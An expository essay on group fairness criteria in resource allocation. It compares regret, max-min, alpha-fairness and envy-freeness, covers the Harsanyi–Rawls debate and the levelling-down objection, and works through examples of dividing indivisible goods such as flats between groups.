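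A third measure is *regret*, how far a group falls short of what it would have under its own best policy. Each group does best when it gets every place, so A's regret is 0.5(1 − a) and B's is 0.1a. *Minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest regret, gives A five sixths of the places. This matches the result of comparing levels only because both groups could reach 0.7 at best, and if B's starting chance were 0.5, the three measures would give three different answers.

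| Measure | A's share of places if B starts at 0.6 | A's share if B starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final level | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Gain over no training | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Regret | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Gain and regret both ignore where the groups started, but they can rank the groups in opposite orders. Under an even split of the places, A gains 0.25 and B gains 0.05, so B looks worse off by gain. Their regrets are also 0.25 and 0.05, so A looks worse off by regret. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, prove that the gap in average gains and the gap in average regrets always add up to the difference between the groups' largest possible gains, here 0.4. Unless that difference is zero, no policy can equalise both average gains and average regrets.

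They also looked at records from a regional homelessness system that offered emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. They defined the utility of a service as a household's estimated chance of leaving homelessness successfully with it. The actual allocation favoured either households with children or those without when measured by gains, and the other group when measured by regret.

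Rawls's later writing gives some reason to prefer levels to gains. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that Rawls came to defend the difference principle as a form of reciprocity, with benefits measured from an equal division of income and wealth. Otsuka argues that gains measured from an unjust status quo would be tainted by earlier injustice. An office that compares gains measures them from present earnings, and so ignores any injustice that produced those earnings.

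Statisticians have other reasons to use regret. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies predictions for several groups at once. If one group's outcomes are hard to predict under any model, its error is always the largest, and a method that minimises the worst error may fit the model to that group alone. Minimising the worst regret, which is a group's error minus its lowest achievable error, removes the problem. The same problem arises with welfare when a group fares badly under every policy, like the immigrants at the employment office, whose welfare is always the lowest but whose regret is zero.

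*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) compares the same three kinds of objective for predicting how much a treatment will help. Its groups are study sites rather than sensitive groups, and its regret is prediction error rather than lost welfare. The paper shows that judging a model by its improvement over a baseline can pull the solution back to the baseline, and in simulations with ten sites this approach did badly at several of them. Minimax regret had the smallest worst-case error. However, in a simple example where sites differ in one coefficient, its solution is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, however many sites lie near either end, which matters when the groups are groups of people.

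In a review of Rawls, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how we can know other people's welfare well enough to apply a principle of justice. His question applies to all three measures.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. Someone who thought every position equally likely would choose the highest average. Readers of *A Theory of Justice* took Rawls to say that people would instead follow the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which judges each option by its worst outcome.

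The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that this rule is irrational. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids accepting it, however small the risk.

Harsanyi objected to the difference principle with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and the doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. The first patient is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that, under the principle, the doctor must treat the second patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do far more good for the first. His broader complaint was that the principle lets any benefit to the worst-off person, however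 slight, outweigh any loss to everybody else.

The objection applies to groups too. Suppose the computer course raised a woman's earnings by $10 instead of $2,000. Max-min fairness would still give every woman a place. Compared with training only men, women would gain $2,000 in total and men would lose $600,000. Leximin can require the same kind of trade between people who are not the worst off. In one of Gibson's examples, it ranks gains of 6, 6 and 2 for three people above gains of 55, 5 and 2, so one person gives up 49 for another to gain 1.

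Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that the maximin criterion of equity is very different from the maximin rule for uncertain choices, and gave reasons for the criterion that do not rely on the rule. That answers the flight example. Rawls later accepted that the rule alone could not justify the difference principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*. One alternative is to protect basic liberties and equal opportunity, guarantee everyone an adequate minimum, and otherwise maximise the average. People could live with the worst outcome under this alternative, so they need not choose as if the worst were certain.

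Rawls replied to the medical example that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence inept, because a country must also decide whether scarce medical resources go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must affect before a different moral principle applies.

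Rawls has a better answer if "macro" refers to the kind of institution rather than the number of people. The principle then applies only to the basic structure of society, and no size threshold is needed. But this reading also excludes hospitals, lenders and employment offices, so anyone who applies max-min fairness between groups there cannot use Rawls's reply and has to defend the $600,000 loss.

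Harsanyi conceded that maximin and utilitarianism usually recommend similar policies, and he thought maximin was a useful approximation in studies of income tax. Cousins and colleagues describe a case where the two recommend different policies. If a group is difficult or impossible to satisfy, maximin may direct all the effort to that group and leave everyone else worse off.

### Between the average and the worst-off group

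A planner who wants to favour worse-off groups without giving them absolute priority can use *α-fairness*, which chooses the policy with the highest value of

U_α(π) = Σ_s V_s(π)^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or Σ_s ln V_s(π) when α = 1. Utilities must be positive, and this α is unrelated to the permitted gap in the equal-utility constraint. A small increase in a group's utility counts in proportion to V_s^(−α). With α = 2, an increase for one group is worth four times the same increase for a group with twice its utility. At α = 0 the formula is a plain sum, and as α grows without limit the choice approaches max-min. Cousins and colleagues use *power means*, which rank policies in the same order when the power is 1 − α.

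The case α = 1 is *Nash welfare*. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the group utilities, so doubling one group's utility makes up for halving another's. Multiplying all of one group's utilities by ten does not change the ranking, which removes part of the difficulty of finding a common scale, but the zero point still matters.

In the example of groups A and B, putting gains into the formula moves A's share of the places as follows.

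| α | A's share of the places |
|---|---|
| 0 (sum of gains) | all |
| ½ | 5/6 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 1/2 |
| 2 | about 3/10 |
| no limit (max-min) | 1/6 |

If the planner uses final levels in the same formula, group A gets every place until α passes about 10. A starts lower and gains more, so the objectives conflict only over the last sixth of the places. Giving those places to A instead of B would raise A's level by 0.083 and lower B's by only 0.017.

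When groups differ in size, the planner must also decide whether to weight them. The formula above counts each group once, so at α = 0 it is the plain sum of the two averages. At the employment office, even this sum favours the women-first policy, $40,750 against $39,500 for training only men. Multiplying each term by the group's population share p_s restores the utilitarian optimum at α = 0. With these weights, the office trains only men until α reaches about 2.3, then gradually moves places to women, and trains every woman once α passes about 11. At an α of about 3.4, its policy gives the same group averages as the lottery for all applicants. No weighted sum of the averages has that outcome as its only optimum.

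*Gini welfare*, which Cousins and colleagues also consider, is a weighted average of group utilities in which groups with lower utility get at least as much weight as those with higher utility. Putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives max-min, and equal weights give the ordinary average.

A planner can compromise over regret in the same way. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) studies a planner who can base decisions on only some of people's characteristics. The planner applies a nonlinear penalty to each subpopulation's regret and minimises the average penalty. If the penalty is the square of regret, group A gets about 96 per cent of the places, compared with five sixths under minimax regret and all of them under the simple average.

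### Redrawing the groups

Dividing people into finer groups can reverse which group max-min fairness puts first. In the earlier example of the town, half the men earn $10,000 without training and half earn $30,000, so max-min fairness between women and men puts women first. But if the office treats low-earning men as a separate group, they are the worst off by a wide margin. All 400 places then go to them, which raises their average to $13,000.

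Splitting a group either lowers the max-min value or leaves it unchanged, because a group's average always lies between the averages of its parts. If the office keeps splitting until every group has one member, the rule becomes max-min between individuals, and Harsanyi's example of the patients applies again. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), using too many subgroups can significantly reduce overall performance.

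Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 possible groups, more than the office has applicants. Computation can be manageable even with many groups, since *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) gives an algorithm for approximate max-min whose requirements depend on the logarithm of the number of groups. But the office still has to know how each group fares.

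*Stable Policy Learning* (2026) constructs two situations that differ only in whether a treatment helps or harms a rare group by a small amount ε. No method can reliably distinguish the two from the data. The group's rarity makes a mistake likely, but it also reduces the effect of that mistake on the population average. If the group's share of the population is p, withholding a helpful treatment from it lowers the average by only p × ε. For a max-min planner, the same mistake lowers the objective by the full ε if the rare group is the worst off.

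Chance can also decide which group appears to be worst off. Suppose earnings vary between people with a standard deviation of $10,000. The average for 400 people then has a standard error of $500, and the average for five people has one of about $4,500. If 20 groups of five all have true averages of $20,000, the lowest average in the records will typically be below $12,000. An office that follows max-min fairness would give its places to that group, even though it is no worse off than the others.

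## When do the criteria agree, and when do they conflict?

The criteria can lead to different policies even when an office knows every group's utility exactly, so better records would prevent mistakes about which group is worst off but would not settle which policy is fair.

Take two groups of equal size and a programme with places for 40 per cent of everyone. A place is worth 0.6 to each member of group 0 and 0.2 to each member of group 1, and people without a place get nothing. If the office treats a share r₀ of group 0 and a share r₁ of group 1, the group utilities are

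V₀ = 0.6 r₀ and V₁ = 0.2 r₁, with r₀ + r₁ ≤ 0.8.

The limit is 0.8 because each group is half of the population, so the places would cover 80 per cent of either group on its own.

A place does three times as much good in group 0 as in group 1, so the utilitarian optimum gives every place to group 0. But everybody wants a place, so envy-freeness requires r₀ = r₁, and the office's best envy-free policy is to treat 40 per cent of each group.

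Under max-min fairness, the office moves places from group 0 to group 1 as long as group 1 is behind. It stops when 0.6 r₀ = 0.2 r₁, where the share treated in group 1 is three times the share in group 0. Because the two shares sum to 0.8, the office treats 20 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1. The equal-utility constraint with α = 0 imposes the same equation and has the same best policy.

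| Policy | Treated, group 0 | Treated, group 1 | V₀ | V₁ | Average | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 80% | 0% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.24 | Group 1, by 0.16 |
| Best envy-free policy | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | None |
| Max-min fair and exactly equal | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Group 0, by 0.24 |

Envy-freeness lowers the average by a third from its highest possible value, and max-min fairness lowers it by half. The policy with equal utilities also produces the most envy, because members of group 0 get 0.12 with their own places but would get 0.36 with the other group's.

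All three policies fill every place, so they differ only in who gets one. If an official fills every place and allows a gap of α between the groups, the average benefit is 0.12 + 0.25α. Setting α to 0.48 gives the utilitarian optimum. Setting it to 0.16 gives the envy-free policy, but only for the values in this example. If a place were worth 0.3 to group 1 instead of 0.2, equal rates would produce a gap of 0.12.

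### What each criterion has to know

Suppose an analyst measures group 1's benefit in units one ninth as large, so that a place is worth 1.8 to its members instead of 0.2. The actual benefits are the same. The envy-free policy still treats 40 per cent of each group, because the unit cancels out of each group's comparison. The max-min policy now treats 60 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1, the reverse of the earlier shares. The utilitarian optimum changes even more and now gives every place to group 1.

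A utilitarian office has to compare gains to know whether a place adds more in one group than in the other, but it does not have to know which group is better off. Max-min fairness and exact equality require the office to compare levels, so it must be able to judge that members of group 1 at 0.12 are as well off as members of group 0 at 0.12. If the office allows a gap of α, it also needs a common unit to measure the gap. Envy-freeness requires none of these comparisons between groups, but it averages over a group's members, so the office still needs a common scale within each group.

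The philosopher Ronald Dworkin emphasized this feature of envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes his thought experiment, in which shipwreck survivors use clamshells to bid for an island's resources, then trade until nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. A survivor who wants leisure and one who wants income can hold different bundles without envying each other.

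Analysts sometimes rescale groups' welfare to make it comparable. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, point out that equal opportunity, which requires a bank to lend to the same share of good borrowers in each group, amounts to equalising the groups' welfare after dividing each group's welfare by the most it could have. In the capacity example, dividing V₀ by 0.6 and V₁ by 0.2 leaves the treatment rates r₀ and r₁. Max-min fairness then treats 40 per cent of each group and no longer conflicts with envy-freeness. But this requires the office to count a fully treated member of group 1 as no worse off than a fully treated member of group 0, which is a substantial moral assumption.

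A constraint that equalizes welfare between groups can hurt the disadvantaged group if the regulator is wrong about how much each group benefits. Suppose a loan is worth the same to everybody, and an unconstrained bank would lend to 50 per cent of group 0 and 30 per cent of group 1, so group 1 is disadvantaged. A regulator who believes that loans are worth twice as much to group 1 will calculate a welfare of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0, and tell the bank to close the gap. The cheapest way to comply is to lend a little more to group 0 and a little less to group 1. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator's assumed utilities identify that group correctly, even if they are wrong in other respects.

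### With enough places for everyone

Most of the conflict in the capacity example comes from scarcity. When treatment is unlimited and the policy may use group membership, some utilitarian optimum is also max-min fair, by the lemma of Frauen and colleagues. Their proof combines each group's best rule into one policy. This policy gives every group the highest utility it can get, so no other policy can raise the lowest group utility or the population average.

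The proof depends on the office being able to follow every group's best rule at once. In the capacity example, each group does best when all its members get places, but doing this for every group would take two and a half times as many places as there are. The office therefore cannot use the combined policy, so the lemma does not apply, and the utilitarian optimum leaves group 1 with nothing.

Unlimited treatment also removes envy. If an office treats everyone who can expect to gain and no one who can expect to lose, each person gets the better of the two decisions, so no one would prefer someone else's. Of the criteria compared here, only exact equality can still require a different policy. The next table gives the two group utilities, V₀ then V₁, as the number of places grows. It uses leximin to break max-min ties.

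| Places for | Utilitarian optimum | Best envy-free policy | Leximin | Exactly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of everyone | 0.48, 0 | 0.24, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.60, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |

Once there are places for two thirds of the population, the office can treat all of group 1 and a third of group 0, which gives both groups 0.20. Group 1 cannot go any higher, so leximin gives any further places to group 0. Under exact equality the office has to leave those places empty, so even with places for everybody it turns away two thirds of group 0.

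### When everyone faces the same rule

Even when treatment is unlimited, an office may have to satisfy action fairness, with one rule for everybody and decisions independent of group membership. Frauen and colleagues explore the consequences in a student-loan example that scores changes in salary from −1 to +1. Women are 20 per cent of the students, and half of each gender has high grades.

| Students | Share of all students | Outcome with a loan | Outcome without |
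|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 10% | 0 | +1 |
| Men, low grades | 40% | 0 | +1 |
| Women, high grades | 10% | −1 | +1 |
| Men, high grades | 40% | +1 | 0 |

In an example where only men with high grades gain from a loan, a bank that may use gender lends to them and to nobody else. Every student then has a utility of 1, so both groups average 1. This policy is the utilitarian optimum, is max-min fair and gives the groups equal utility, but it violates action fairness because no woman gets a loan.

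Under action fairness, the bank can distinguish students only by their grades. Low-grade students all lose from a loan, so it never lends to them. If it lends to a share h of the students with high grades, women average 1 − h and men average 0.5 + 0.5h. Everyone's average is therefore

0.2(1 − h) + 0.8(0.5 + 0.5h) = 0.6 + 0.2h.

The overall average is highest at h = 1, but women then average 0. Women and men have the same average when 1 − h = 0.5 + 0.5h, which gives h = 1/3. The lower of the two averages is also highest there.

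| Policy | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to high-grade men only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best action-fair policy (h = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Action-fair and max-min fair (h = 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

These figures differ from those that follow from the paper's derivation because Frauen and colleagues sum over the two grade levels within each gender without weighting each by one half, which doubles every group's utility. Their formula gives the unrestricted policy an average of 2, although the maximum is 1. The error changes the best policy only where that policy depends on the allowed gap α. With the weights, the bank lends to a share (1 + 2α)/3 of high-grade students instead of the paper's (1 + α)/3, and the constraint stops binding at α = 1 instead of 2.

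Action fairness makes women worse off here, because a rule designed mostly around men gives loans to the women whom loans harm most. Max-min fairness undoes some of this harm but makes men worse off. Some envy remains even under max-min fairness. Women and men get loans at the same rate, one in six, but a woman given a randomly chosen man's decision would average 3/4 instead of 2/3, because her chance of a loan would no longer depend on her grades.

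Max-min fairness and exact equality coincide in this example, which is an instance of a second lemma. For two groups under a shared, action-fair rule, the two criteria coincide if, starting from the max-min policy, the office could still help the worse-off group by changing how often it treats some type of person found in both groups. It could treat such people more often if treatment helps those in the worse-off group, or less often if treatment harms them.

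Now suppose the max-min policy left the groups unequal. The office could change the treatment of those people slightly so that the worse-off group gained. The other group might lose, but a small enough change would still leave that group better off than the first. The lowest utility would then have risen, which is impossible if the policy was max-min fair. So the utilities must be equal. For the other direction, take the policy with the highest average utility among those that are action-fair and exactly equal. When groups are equal, the population average equals each group's utility. If that average were below the max-min level, the max-min policy, which is also exactly equal, would have a higher average, and the first policy would not be the best.

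The proof assumes that the small change leaves decisions independent of group membership. This holds if the people affected are equally common in both groups. In the student-loan example, high grades are equally common among women and men, but few characteristics in real records are so evenly spread.

In the capacity example, too, max-min fairness moves the two groups towards equality as long as the office can help the worse-off group at the better-off group's expense. The two criteria lead to different allocations when the worse-off group has already received everything the programme can give it.

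Frauen and colleagues construct a version of the loan example where that happens. A loan now helps everybody. It raises every woman's outcome from −1 to 0. It raises a man's from 0 to 1 if his grades are low and from 0 to 2 if they are high. Lending to everyone is the utilitarian optimum, and it is also action-fair and max-min fair. Women average 0, men average 1.5, and the average over all students is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. (The paper's unweighted formula gives 2.4.)

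Women can do no better than 0 under any policy and men can do no worse than 0, so the groups can be exactly equal only at 0. That requires giving a loan to every woman and no man, which lowers the average from 1.2 to 0 without making women better off.

If the bank must also use the same rule for both genders, it cannot achieve exact equality. Lending to a share h of high-grade students produces a gap of 1 + 0.5h, whatever the bank does for low-grade students. The smallest possible gap is 1, which the bank reaches by refusing all high-grade students.

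| Policy | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to everyone | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Exactly equal utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap under a shared rule | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last policy narrows the gap from 1.5 to 1, so an official who monitored only the gap would record it as progress. But women lose half a point and men lose a whole point. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite a similar result by Hu and Chen for classifiers, where a stricter limit on the gap can leave both groups worse off.

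### The levelling-down objection

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) gives a minimal case in which one person has a well-being of 2 and another has 1, and then both have 1. Anyone who valued equality alone would have to call this an improvement. The levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, counts against every view on which only equality matters.

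Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that research on fair algorithms has drifted into such a view, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so closing the gap counts as success however it happens. In their example, software that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high risk and accept some false alarms, but at some point further flags would reduce accuracy too much. They can still shrink the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but then more cancers go untreated and no Black patient is better off.

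Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to developers choosing the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness measure. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the most accurate solution raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. When they ran introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the better-off group's rate fell in both. They also cite a review of image-recognition methods by Zietlow and co-authors, in which most methods narrowed the gap by finding a smaller share of the true cases in every group.

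A fall in the better-off group's rate is levelling down only if the loss is unnecessary for the other group's gain. When the office in the capacity example moves from rates of 80 and 0 per cent to 20 and 60 per cent, group 0 loses 0.36 and group 1 gains 0.12. The move may be a bad one, for the reasons Harsanyi gave, but it is not levelling down, because each place that group 0 loses goes to somebody in group 1.

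As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach some minimum rate of good decisions but do not limit how far any group may exceed it. On census income data, they raised women's rate of positive decisions to match men's without changing the men's rate. Accuracy fell more than under ordinary parity. The test did not limit the total number of positive decisions, which helped. An office with places for 40 per cent could not raise group 1's rate from zero without taking places from group 0.

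### Egalitarian replies

Few egalitarians value equality alone. Larry Temkin, whom Gustafsson quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everybody is. But he denies that it would be better to blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." Temkin also rejects an assumption that he thinks underlies the levelling-down objection. In *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, Doran (2009) describes this assumption as the view that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody.

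A planner who treats equality as one value among several could maximise the population average minus λ times the gap between the two groups. Frauen and colleagues train their method on an objective of this form. Lowering only the better-off group's utility by one unit shrinks the gap by one and reduces the average by that group's share of the population, so the planner gains from levelling down only if λ is larger than that share. The share is 0.8 in the loan example where everybody gains, and 0.5 in the capacity example with places for 80 per cent of people. In the capacity example, any λ between 0.25 and 0.5 leads the planner to the leximin policy, which gives the groups utilities of 0.36 and 0.20 and leaves no place empty.

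Gustafsson argues that a limit of this kind can shrink to almost nothing. Temkin measures inequality by adding up the differences between all pairs of people. If one person has 2 and everybody else has 1, this measure grows without limit as the population grows, and levelling down the one person would remove all the inequality while losing one unit of well-being. To avoid recommending this, an egalitarian who uses the measure must give inequality almost no weight. The argument does not apply to measures based on the average difference between people, but it does apply to the gap between two group averages, because that gap ignores the groups' sizes. If the better-off group is 1 per cent of the population, any λ above 0.01 favours levelling it down.

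Pluralism alone does not require the planner to keep λ low enough. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that the usual pluralist reply is inadequate against the practical worry that egalitarians must sometimes think we ought to reduce inequality even when nobody benefits.

Another reply is that narrowing the gap does benefit someone. O'Neill (2008) argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that inequality is bad because of what it does to people's relations with each other. It marks some of them as inferiors, gives others power over them, weakens self-respect and encourages servility. If men's salaries are much higher than women's, women may suffer in these ways even though their own salaries have not changed. Narrowing the gap could then make women better off, and the salary figures in the loan example would not show it.

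If O'Neill is right, an office should include such harms in group utility. Max-min fairness would then favour narrower gaps without any separate concern for equality. But records of earnings or health rarely cover status or domination, so an official who believes such harms exist has to guess how large they are.

Levelling down can also make relations between groups worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. White and Black residents had equal access to pools, since there were none, but the city had made clear that it preferred no pools to shared ones. They contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which faced a lawsuit to stop it from granting marriage licences to same-sex couples and suspended all marriage licences until the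 courts settled the question. The suspension was temporary, and gay and lesbian residents understood it as support. Both governments withdrew a benefit from everyone, so comparing who received the benefit cannot distinguish the two cases.

A planner could instead keep equality as a goal and protect each group with a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests requiring equal utilities on condition that no group is better off than it would be with no fairness requirement. Read literally, this condition would hold group 1 at 0 in the capacity example, because group 1 has 0 under the utilitarian optimum, and equality would then reduce group 0 to 0 as well. To block levelling down, the condition has to say that no group may be *worse* off than its baseline. That version protects the men in the loan example where everybody gains. Under scarcity, though, it also blocks every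 transfer, because group 0 could never fall below the 0.48 it has when it gets every place.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prefer equal welfare to max-min fairness partly because a regulator can impose it on a bank that cares only about profit and let the bank find the most profitable way to comply. To check max-min fairness, the regulator would have to compare the bank's policy with every alternative. But lending to nobody always satisfies the equal-welfare constraint, and a bank will do that if every other way of complying loses money.

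## Can indivisible goods be shared without envy between groups?

If a housing authority has one vacant flat and households from two groups want it, the group that doesn't get it will envy the group that does. The authority could prevent envy by leaving the flat empty, but that helps no one. A lottery would give both groups the same chance, but one group would still end up without the flat. *Centralized Group Equitability and Individual Envy-Freeness in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with a single item and two groups of equal size to show that exact equality between groups can be impossible.

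Researchers who study such goods therefore usually tolerate a little envy. An allocation is *envy-free up to one good*, or EF1, if for every pair of people i and j there is some good g in j's share such that

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j without g).

Person i may envy person j only if ignoring one of j's goods would end the envy. The good stays with j.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share five identical laptops. If Ann gets one and the others get two each, Ann envies each of them, but would not if that person had one laptop fewer, so the division is envy-free up to one good (EF1). If Ann gets none, Ben three and Cara two, the division is not EF1. A stricter version, EFX, requires the envy to end no matter which of the envied person's goods is removed, even the least valuable.

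People can always reach an EF1 division by taking turns picking goods, if the value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods. If Ann picks before Ben in every round, she never envies him. Ben likes each of his picks at least as much as Ann's pick in the next round, so he would not envy her if her first pick were removed.

EF1 between individuals is no use when each person gets at most one good, such as a flat or a training place. If an authority gives 100 flats to 100 men and none to 100 women, the division is still EF1, because each woman's envy of any man disappears once she ignores his only flat. The test has to compare what whole groups receive to detect this, and researchers disagree about what a group is.

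### Groups that share one bundle

In some problems, the members of a group use the same goods together. Suppose two university departments divide three rooms, A, B and C. In each department, one person wants A and B, another wants B and C, and a third wants A and C. If a department gets neither of the rooms a member wants, that member envies the other department, which has both, and would still envy it if one of those rooms were ignored. A department needs at least two rooms to avoid this for all its members, and three rooms aren't enough for both departments to have two.

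Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2017), in *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, report that divisions that satisfy every member exist only for small groups. They propose satisfying a fraction of each group instead, and call this *democratic fairness*. For two groups of any size, they give a procedure that makes the division EF1 for at least half of each group, provided extra goods never make anyone worse off. They prove that no procedure can guarantee more than half.

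A larger version of the example shows why. Suppose there are many rooms, and each department has one member for every possible list of, say, 101 rooms. The two members who share a list are both satisfied only if its rooms are split almost evenly between the departments, which happens for few of the lists. For the rest, only one of the two is satisfied, so the satisfied fractions of the two departments add up to just over one.

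Segal-Halevi and Suksompong recommend democratic fairness for large groups such as cities or countries, where a majority can approve a division. Democratic fairness protects a sensitive group such as women less well, because the dissatisfied half of the women could be the poorer half.

Another approach satisfies everybody but ignores more goods. A division among k groups is PROP-c if every member would value their group's share at no less than 1/k of the value of all the goods after adding at most c goods that the group did not get. Manurangsi and Suksompong's *Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups* (2021) connected such problems to discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a set can be divided when many people care about different parts of it. Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that n people can always split goods into two piles so that nobody sees an imbalance larger than a constant times √n goods,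 however many goods there are.

*Nearly Tight Bounds for Proportional Group Fair Divisions and One-Sided Discrepancy* (Shekhovtsov, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest c that always works grows roughly as √(n/k), the square root of the average group size. Take one group of a million people and 99 groups of one person each. Ignoring constant factors, earlier bounds by Manurangsi and Meka (2026) placed c between 10 and 1,000, and the new bounds place it between 100 and about 330. Earlier proofs ensured that nobody's group got much more or much less than its share. The improvement comes from preventing only shortfalls, which is all that fairness requires. The new proof therefore first gives away a small part of the goods, mostly to large groups, whose members are the hardest to satisfy.

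A guarantee that holds only after removing 100 goods is useful only when there are far more than 100 goods to allocate, so it is no use to a housing authority with 80 flats.

### Groups whose members each get an item

A household lives in one flat and gets no benefit from its neighbour's. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, study this case, with Singapore's ethnic quotas for public housing as one motivation. They value a set of flats S for group p by the best way of assigning them within the group:

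v_p(S) = the highest total utility that members of p can get from S, with at most one flat each.

A division is EF1 between groups if v_p(M_p) ≥ v_p(M_q without j) for some flat j, where M_p and M_q are the flats of groups p and q.

Flats can always be divided so that any envy one group feels toward another would end if one of the other group's flats were ignored. The authority hands out flats one at a time, always to a group that no other group envies, so any envy a new flat causes would end if that flat were ignored. If every group is envied, some groups form a circle in which each prefers the next group's flats to its own. Each group in the circle then takes the next group's flats, which makes all of them better off, and the authority repeats this until there is a group that nobody envies.

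Finding the EF1 division with the highest total utility is much harder. Benabbou and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even with three groups, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The best EF1 division can also leave flats empty. In their example, group 1 has two households, group 2 has three, and each household values the flats as follows.

| Flat | Group 1 | Group 2 |
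|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 each | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 each | 8 each |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The highest total under EF1 is 20, with flats 1 and 2 for group 1 and flats 3 and 4 for group 2. The third household in group 2 would like flat 5. But if it moved in, group 1 could ignore flat 3 and would still value flats 4 and 5 at 5, against 4 for its own. So flat 5 does nothing for anyone, which is a case of levelling down. A division that gives group 1 flats 1 and 3 and gives group 2 the rest is EF1 and leaves no useful flat unused, but its total is only 15. (Benabbou and colleagues print 17, but their own values add up to 15.)

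If the authority hands out every flat and maximises Nash welfare, the product of the groups' values, it also avoids waste. But this guarantees only a weaker form of EF1, in which a group judges the other's flats by how much they would add to its own. Benabbou and colleagues left open whether a division can always be both EF1 and free of waste, but they give a fast method for finding one when each household wants some flats equally and the rest not at all.

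### Every coalition at once

Conitzer and co-authors (2019) compared every possible set of people with every other, without fixing any groups in advance. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2019 paper showed that two relaxed versions of this standard hold whenever an allocation is *locally optimal* for Nash welfare, here the product of everyone's utilities. An allocation is locally optimal if no transfer of a single item from one person to another raises that product. An authority using this method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, since women and men are two of the sets compared.

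The relaxation is generous, though, because it ignores one good per person rather than one per group, as Scarlett, Teh and Zick (2023) point out in *For One and All*. If 100 men have one flat each, for example, the test ignores all 100 flats. They think the standard would arguably be impossible to meet if it ignored only one good per group. For groups chosen in advance, they regard Conitzer and co-authors' standard as the weaker one.

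*Group Envy Freeness and Group Pareto Efficiency in Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2020) uses an intermediate condition, under which no group of a given size envies another. It also defines approximate versions, since allocations that meet the exact conditions may not exist.

### Correcting for group size

If one group has 800 members and another has 200, nobody would expect them to receive the same number of places. *Weighted envy-freeness*, which Chakraborty and co-authors introduced in 2020, divides each group's value by its weight, usually its size. The version up to one good, WEF1, requires for some good g in the other group's share B_k′ that

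v_k(B_k) / w_k ≥ v_k(B_k′ without g) / w_k′.

Here v_k is the total value that group k puts on a set of goods, and w_k is its number of members.

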